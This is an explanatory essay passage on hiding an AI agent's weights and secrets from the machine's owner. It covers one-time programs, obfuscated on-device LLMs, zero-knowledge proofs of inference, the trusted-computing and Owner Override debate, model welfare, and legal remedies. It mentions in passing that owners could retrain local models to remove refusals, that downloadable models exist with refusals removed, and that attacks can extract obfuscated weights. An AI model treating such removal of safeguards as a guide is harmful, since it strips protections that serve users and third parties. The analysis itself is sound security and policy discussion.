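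Even a perfect obfuscator could not stop an owner from using a program again. Suppose the provider sends an obfuscated assistant that allows one fare search. The owner copies it, runs the search, deletes the used version and starts again from the copy. If s is the program's starting state and x is the input, the output depends only on these and on any random numbers r the program receives:

output = P(s, x, r)

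If the owner runs the program again from the same starting state s, the program has no record of the first run. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum conclude in *One-Time Programs* (2008) that software alone cannot enforce a single use. Matthew Green's blog post, also called *One-Time Programs* (2022), notes that the sender can prevent this "reset attack" by taking part in every run, but that requires a remote party.

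The same argument applies to refusals. Obfuscation would hide the model's weights, but the owner could still make a thousand copies of the model and ask each one the same forbidden question in different words.

### One-time programs

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that very simple hardware can restore the limit. Their device, a one-time memory, stores two keys. It gives the user whichever key they choose, never releases the other, and performs no other computation.

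A provider could use these devices to let the mail assistant's owner run a secret program once:

1. The provider writes the program as a circuit of logic gates joined by wires.
2. It gives each wire two random keys, one that stands for 0 and one that stands for 1.
3. It encrypts each gate's table, so that a pair of input keys unlocks only the key for the correct output.
4. It sends the owner the encrypted tables and one memory device for each bit of the input. Each device holds the two keys for its bit.
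5. The owner chooses an input and takes the matching key from each device.
6. The laptop works through the gates with these keys and reads the result.

The owner can copy the encrypted tables freely but has the keys for only one input, so running the program again gives the same answer. To allow ten uses, a provider sends ten such programs, each with its own memories.

Goldwasser and colleagues chose this device over a complete protected processor because simpler hardware is cheaper and easier to check. The device only has to keep the key that the owner did not request secret and stop the owner from resetting the bit that records whether the device has been used. The physical attacks on consoles and microcontrollers suggest that some owners could break a cheap device, but its designers have far less to defend than the designers of a TEE.

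As of 2022, Green knew of nobody who had built one-time memories for real use. He and several colleagues tried to imitate them with the counter lockboxes that phones use to limit passcode guesses. One lockbox holds the first key and opens with the password "0", the other holds the second key and opens with "1", and each allows a single attempt. The user does not know which lockbox is which. An honest user tries the same password on both and gets one key. A cheat whose first attempt succeeds can switch passwords and get the other key too. This works half the time, so the design needs many lockboxes to make cheating unlikely. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (Zhao, 2019) instead uses a TEE, either to run the whole program once or to serve as the one-time memory.

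A one-time program suits a short task, such as checking a password and releasing a key, much better than a language model. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 8 billion multiplications per token. If each multiplication takes 100 gates and each encrypted gate takes 32 bytes, one token needs:

8 billion × 100 × 32 bytes ≈ 26 terabytes

The provider would have to send that much new data for every token, because the tables are safe to use only once.

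### Protection that buys time

Some methods try to delay an attacker without proving that the attack is hard. In the late 1990s, Hohl proposed scrambling a mobile agent's code and giving the agent an expiry date, so that it would become invalid before anyone could decipher the code. Hohl later acknowledged that nobody knew whether any scrambling method was hard enough to undo, or how to calculate a safe expiry date.

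The method also works only for secrets that lose their value before a thief can extract them, such as short-lived access tokens. It can't protect the model's weights, which will be as useful next year as they are today.

White-box cryptography hides a key inside the code that uses it, typically by merging the key with large tables of numbers. Its record is poor. Stanley Chow and colleagues published a white-box version of AES, the standard encryption method, in 2002, and other researchers broke it in 2004. In a 2017 contest, attackers broke all 94 of the white-box AES programs submitted, and the strongest lasted 28 days. Companies still use such code in payment and video apps, where they can replace the keys regularly.

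Similar scrambling now protects some language models on phones and PCs. A TEE keeps the secret that undoes the scrambling, while a fast but unprotected graphics processor works on the scrambled weights. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) tests a stronger scrambling method against known attacks. Under this method, the copies that one attack produced were 27.4 percentage points less accurate than under an earlier method, with about the same overhead. A later attack may do better, as later attacks repeatedly did against white-box AES.

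### Proving which model ran

Cryptography is better at showing outsiders that a computation was correct than at hiding it from the person who runs it. Suppose the booking service wants evidence that the mail assistant's approved safety filter checked a message. A succinct proof, which is short and quick to check, can provide this without a TEE:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, c, a short value that fixes the filter's weights without revealing them.
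2. The laptop runs the filter on the message x, gets the result y, and produces a proof, π.
3. The booking service runs a small program, Verify(c, x, y, π), and accepts the result only if the check passes.

If the proof passes the check, the filter with those weights almost certainly produces y from x. The booking service does not have to run the filter, and a zero-knowledge version of the proof also hides the weights from it. But the laptop needs the weights to produce the proof, so the zero-knowledge version hides nothing from the laptop's owner.

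Producing a proof takes much longer than running the model. *DiFR* (2025) collects results from earlier systems, including zkLLM. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measures zkLLM on a smaller model, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves the steps of a model's calculation as part of a system for verifying training.

| Source of the figure | Model | Work proved | Proving time |
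|---|---|---|---|
| *DiFR*, citing a 2025 system | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One token | 2,646 s |
| *DiFR*, citing zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | One pass through the model | 803 s, plus 986 s for the commitment |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, testing zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | One inference | 388.3 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | One pass over 512 tokens | 130.6 s |
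| *zkLLMPoT* | 125 million | One pass over 512 tokens | 15.7 s |

The systems ran on different hardware and do not all prove the same operations. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time with zkLLM would take about 18 days. This estimate may be too high, because a model can process a finished answer in a single pass, and the *zkLLMPoT* figures suggest that proving such a pass could take minutes. Proving the computation of a small safety filter is more realistic than proving that of a whole agent.

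Two other designs save time. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately so that many computers can share the work, though this is little help to someone with one laptop. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes committing to the whole calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then revealing only the values along a path through the network. The check takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM, but the proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes. The proof also exposes the weights along the path, and a single check could miss an error elsewhere.

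A proof also cannot make the owner use the approved model. The owner can send the message through another program, and it will only lack a proof. The booking service can reject messages without one, but a stranger who receives a fraudulent email from the same laptop will not know to ask for a proof.

A proof also does not show that the inputs were real. An owner who gives the assistant a false date can produce a valid proof of what the model concludes from it. Hohl found that his own method for checking mobile agents likewise could not detect a host that lied about an agent's input. Signatures help with some inputs. If an airline signs its fares, the proof can include a check of the signature, although the owner might still supply yesterday's signed fare. Signatures do not help with the owner's files or the time on the laptop's clock, because nobody outside the laptop signs them.

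## Whether a machine should keep secrets from its owner

The dispute over whether a provider should be able to hide secrets from a machine's owner began long before AI agents, when technology companies planned to put a security chip in every PC. It is separate from the technical question of whether a provider can hide an agent's secrets from the owner.

### The trusted-computing debate

In the early 2000s, an alliance that included Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD promoted a standard for more secure PCs called "trusted computing". The alliance produced the TPM, the chip that owners can now use to check their start-up software. Microsoft also planned a larger system, Palladium, which would isolate programs' memory from the operating system and let programs seal data and attest to outsiders.

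In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) argued that trusted computing would hand control of a PC to whoever wrote its software. Anderson's example is a law firm that has received sealed documents from a thousand clients. The firm would need each client's permission to switch to a rival word processor, so it would keep the old one and the software company could raise the price. Anderson also expected censorship to spread. Courts would first order computers to delete illegal images, then libellous documents, and a dictatorship could erase everything a dissident had written.

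Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called trusted computing "treacherous computing". In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Stallman imagines a boss who emails an order to shred audit documents. An employee could forward an ordinary email to a reporter, but trusted computing would keep this one from opening on the reporter's computer.

In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, IBM researcher Safford (2002) replied that the critics had confused the chip with Palladium and with copy protection. The chip cannot run programs or block them. It stores the owner's keys where a virus cannot copy them, and the owner can switch it off. It would also be poorly suited to use against owners, because its designers had not tried to make it resist physical attack. Safford disliked copy protection too, but thought that rejecting the chip over it would be like banning encryption because terrorists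 use it.

For some years, events supported Safford's view. Stallman wrote in 2015 that TPMs had failed as a tool for copy protection and were harmless. He reversed that judgement in 2022 because the newer TPM 2 supports remote attestation. Google's Play Integrity service already checks whether a phone runs an official version of Android, so some banking apps refuse to run on GrapheneOS, a modified version.

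### Owner Override

In *Trusted Computing*, Schoen (2003) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, accepted most of the design and objected mainly to attestation. An attestation shows that software has changed, but not whether a virus or the owner changed it. A bank can use attestation to protect its customers from viruses, but a website can also use it to shut out a rival's browser.

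Schoen proposed a feature called Owner Override, which lets an owner who is physically at the computer make the chip sign any measurements they choose. *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen's short article in Linux Journal, describes the mechanism.

override evidence = Sign(attestation key, m′, nonce)

Here m′ is whatever the owner enters in place of the true measurement, m. The signature is still genuine, so an outsider who receives the approved measurement can conclude only that the approved software is running or that the owner wants to give that impression.

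The override requires both the owner's credentials and someone at the machine. A virus or a hijacked agent with root could not use it, and neither could a thief without the credentials. The table follows Schoen's analysis, except for the last row, which applies that analysis to an agent's provider.

| Use of attestation | Does it still work with Owner Override? |
|---|---|
| An owner checks a laptop for tampering | Yes |
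| A bank checks whether a virus has altered a customer's computer | Yes, unless the customer chooses to hide the change |
| An employer checks the laptops it lends to staff | Yes, because the employer is the owner |
| A website admits only one company's browser | No, because the owner can report that browser while using another |
| An online game shuts out players who run cheating software | No |
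| A research project relies on calculations from volunteers' computers | No |
| A provider sends weights only to approved software in a TEE | No, because the owner can report that software and supply a key of their own |

Schoen acknowledged the losses but pointed out that outsiders had never had these guarantees on ordinary PCs. *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), an unsigned blog post, compared the override to letting anyone forge certificates and said it would make attestation useless. The first three rows suggest that this is overstated. The post is more persuasive in arguing that sealed storage, which Schoen wanted to keep, is the main cause of lock-in. Anderson's law firm, for instance, would still be locked in by its sealed documents even if it could falsify every attestation.

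The two sides also disagreed about consent. Some developers of trusted computing said that owners could always decline to attest. Schoen answered that owners would face enormous pressure to attest if important services required it. The blog post argued in response that attestation would also make possible services that companies would not otherwise offer.

Which argument fits depends on what the provider would do without attestation. If the mail assistant's provider would otherwise keep its model on its own servers, attestation lets the owner run the assistant offline. If the provider already ships an open version and then locks it, the owner loses the open version. The banking apps that reject GrapheneOS look more like the second case, since banks served customers online long before they could check a phone's operating system.

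According to Schoen, the companies resisted Owner Override. Schneier notes in *Trusted Computing Best Practices* that the industry group's later principles did say the reporting mechanism should be "fully under the owner's control". But an owner who can turn reporting on or off may still be unable to control what the chip reports.

### Secrets, outsiders and misuse

A provider's first reason to shield an agent is commercial. If one customer can copy the weights and resell them, the provider may decide not to ship them. The best objection is that a shield can lock the customer in to the provider. After two years, the mail assistant's memory might describe hundreds of the owner's contacts and unfinished tasks. If only the provider's software can open that memory, the owner is in the same position as Anderson's law firm. The shield can also hide instructions that work against the owner, such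 as a paid preference for one airline.

A machine may also have reason to keep other people's credentials and data secret from its owner, because those people never agreed to trust the owner. Anderson repeats a point from Roger Needham, who directed Microsoft's research in Europe, that a car's odometer should resist its owner because someone may want to turn it back before selling the car. The booking service's limit on fare searches works similarly. But Stallman's example of a shredding order shows that a third party's secret may be evidence of wrongdoing. Third parties can also often protect themselves even if the machine keeps no secrets from its owner, as the booking service does when it issues a token that it can cancel.

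Shielding could also prevent misuse, because the owner could not retrain the model to stop refusing. But anyone can download an open-weight model with its refusals removed, so shielding helps only where the protected model is more dangerous than those. Anderson's warning about censorship applies here too, because shielding that stops an owner from removing a refusal to commit fraud would also stop them from removing refusals that a provider or government added later for worse reasons.

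### The agent's possible interests

Some philosophers add that the agent itself might need protection. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) very tentatively suggest that suitable computer programs could be conscious, though they do not think it is obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious. They argue that if an AI has moral status, both its developer and anyone who starts a copy of it must consider its welfare.

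On this view, an owner could do harm by using ordinary powers. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one. An owner who rewinds an agent to repeat a distressing request 1,000 times would cause 1,000 times the distress of a single run, even though the agent would not remember the earlier runs. They also write that pirating a digital mind could amount to kidnapping. The agent's consent would not settle the matter, because its makers could have designed it to agree.

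They argue for public oversight, in which society would need to govern any hardware that can hold such minds and monitor privately owned computers. A TEE that only the provider could open would not meet this demand, because it might protect the agent from its owner but could also hide mistreatment by the provider.

In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026), a co-founder of DeepMind, rejects the premise, arguing that AI systems feel nothing and that consciousness very likely requires a living body. Suleyman says that a model's statements that it may have moral status are not evidence if a company trained it on text that says so. Suleyman also warns that an AI that believed it had rights would be much harder to control. The point about training weakens models' statements about themselves as evidence, but it does not show that they lack experience. The warning about control concerns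 the effects of the belief, so it would matter whether or not the belief were true.

Anthropic says it is highly uncertain about its models' moral status, but it has taken small precautions. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, showed what the company called "apparent distress" with users who kept requesting harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could. In *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Anthropic announced that both models could end persistently abusive chats in its consumer apps as a last resort. The user can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message to continue the old one.

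Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) added rules, effective in November, on abusive behaviour towards its models. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) quotes the company as saying Claude's ability to end conversations will remain the main form of enforcement.

This exit depends on whoever runs the model. Anthropic controls the program that closes Claude's conversations. On the all-local mail assistant's laptop, the runtime does that job, so the owner could delete the exit or restore a state saved before the assistant used it. Making the exit binding would require running both the model and the runtime in a TEE with rollback protection.

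### One operation, several purposes

In September 2026, a GitHub user published the "AI Torture Chamber", a project that pushes small open models towards the language of pain. Salvaggio (2026) explains in *What the 'AI Torture Chamber' Debate Got Wrong About the Research* that the project borrowed its method from a scientific experiment. The researchers had found a pattern in models' internal activity that corresponds to harm directed at the model itself. When they added this pattern to a running model's activity, the model expressed more distress. They did not claim that models consciously feel pain.

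The project added the same kind of signal at higher strengths, in one case to a model on a MacBook. Cameron Berg, one of the researchers, called the project "gratuitously cruel". Koebler (2026) treated the affair as absurd in *Someone ‘Torturing’ LLMs in a Robot Prison Has Triggered the Dumbest Debate*. The processor was adding lists of numbers in both the researchers' experiment and the project, so the arithmetic alone can't show whether either was cruel.

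An owner who reads a mail assistant's memory may be stealing the weights, looking for the cause of a strange email, or studying whether the model favours one airline. The processor receives the same request in each case and cannot distinguish these purposes, so a trusted execution environment (TEE) blocks all three.

A manufacturer could issue digital credentials to repairers and researchers and have the chip check them. The credentials would show who was asking but not why, and the manufacturer could decide who was allowed to investigate its own products.

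People can consider purpose when they apply a rule. Anthropic's ban on cruelty, for example, covers only extreme cases with "no discernible purpose" and exempts testing and research. Rigid enforcement could block legitimate uses. In 2003, Anderson expected new British copyright rules to take away blind people's right to use screen-reading software on electronic books. Readers could ignore such a rule and the police would be unlikely to prosecute them, but a hardware lock would enforce it every time.

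### Open inspectors, narrow secrets and owner-held keys

Publishing the code that runs inside a TEE still leaves the weights and instructions secret. Bostrom and Shulman's proposal for examining private computers might help here. An AI inspector with full access would look for crimes, report whether it had found any, and then erase everything else it had learned. Its code could be open for all sides to check.

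A similar inspector inside the mail assistant's TEE could read the hidden instructions and report to the owner only whether they favour an airline. The owner and the provider would have to agree on who builds it. For AI systems that enforce treaties, Bostrom and Shulman propose that the less skilled party design the system and the more skilled party inspect it, which makes a hidden trap less likely. An owners' association could therefore write the inspector, and the provider could check that it reveals nothing beyond that one answer. The inspector would work better on written instructions than on weights, since nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its weights.

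Another approach is to limit what the machine hides from its owner. Safford's chip protects keys and leaves the rest of the computer open. The mail assistant could likewise seal only the booking token and leave its code, instructions and memory readable, so that the owner could repair it, audit it or move to a competitor. This protects the booking service well but offers little to a provider whose main asset is the weights. It also would not stop an owner from altering the assistant so that it no longer refuses certain requests.

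Owners could also hold the keys that decide what their machines run. Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012) contrasts two ways to build a TPM. Under "lockdown", the chip comes with the signing keys already chosen, and the owner can start only software signed with them. Under "certainty", the owner chooses the keys, and the chip reports whether the start-up software's signature matches. The second design protects the owner from tampering without letting the manufacturer block the owner's choice of software. But outsiders can still reject that choice, as GrapheneOS users have found with their banks.

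### Law in place of a lock

Contracts, copyright and trade-secret law can forbid an owner from reselling an agent's weights even when the weights are not hidden from the owner. A court can consider why someone copied a file and treat a repairer differently from a thief. But courts act after the event and cannot recall weights that have spread across the internet, and misuse on a disconnected laptop may leave no evidence.

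Anti-circumvention law makes it unlawful to break a technical lock. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 does this for locks that control access to copyrighted works. It has permanent exceptions for some reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing, and the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years. In 2024, the Copyright Office declined to recommend a temporary exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. It found that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms. It is unsettled whether copyright covers a model's weights.

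Such laws can restrict much more than copying. Anderson reports that the printer maker Lexmark won an injunction against chips that let other companies' cartridges work in its printers. An appeals court overturned the injunction in 2004, but Anderson expected this kind of legal uncertainty to favour large companies that can afford long cases.

Exemptions also have a practical limit. European law lets companies reverse engineer a competitor's software to make compatible products, but Anderson observes that this is a right "to try, not to succeed". A researcher with legal permission to examine the mail assistant would still have to break its TEE.

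Lawmakers can instead place duties on the companies that make the locks. Anderson cites a European directive on electronic waste that required member states to stop manufacturers from using chips to prevent recycling. A comparable rule could require AI providers to let owners export an agent's memory, or to show hidden instructions to independent auditors, while the weights stayed sealed. Anderson expected European regulators to rule against trusted computing only after society had come to depend on it.
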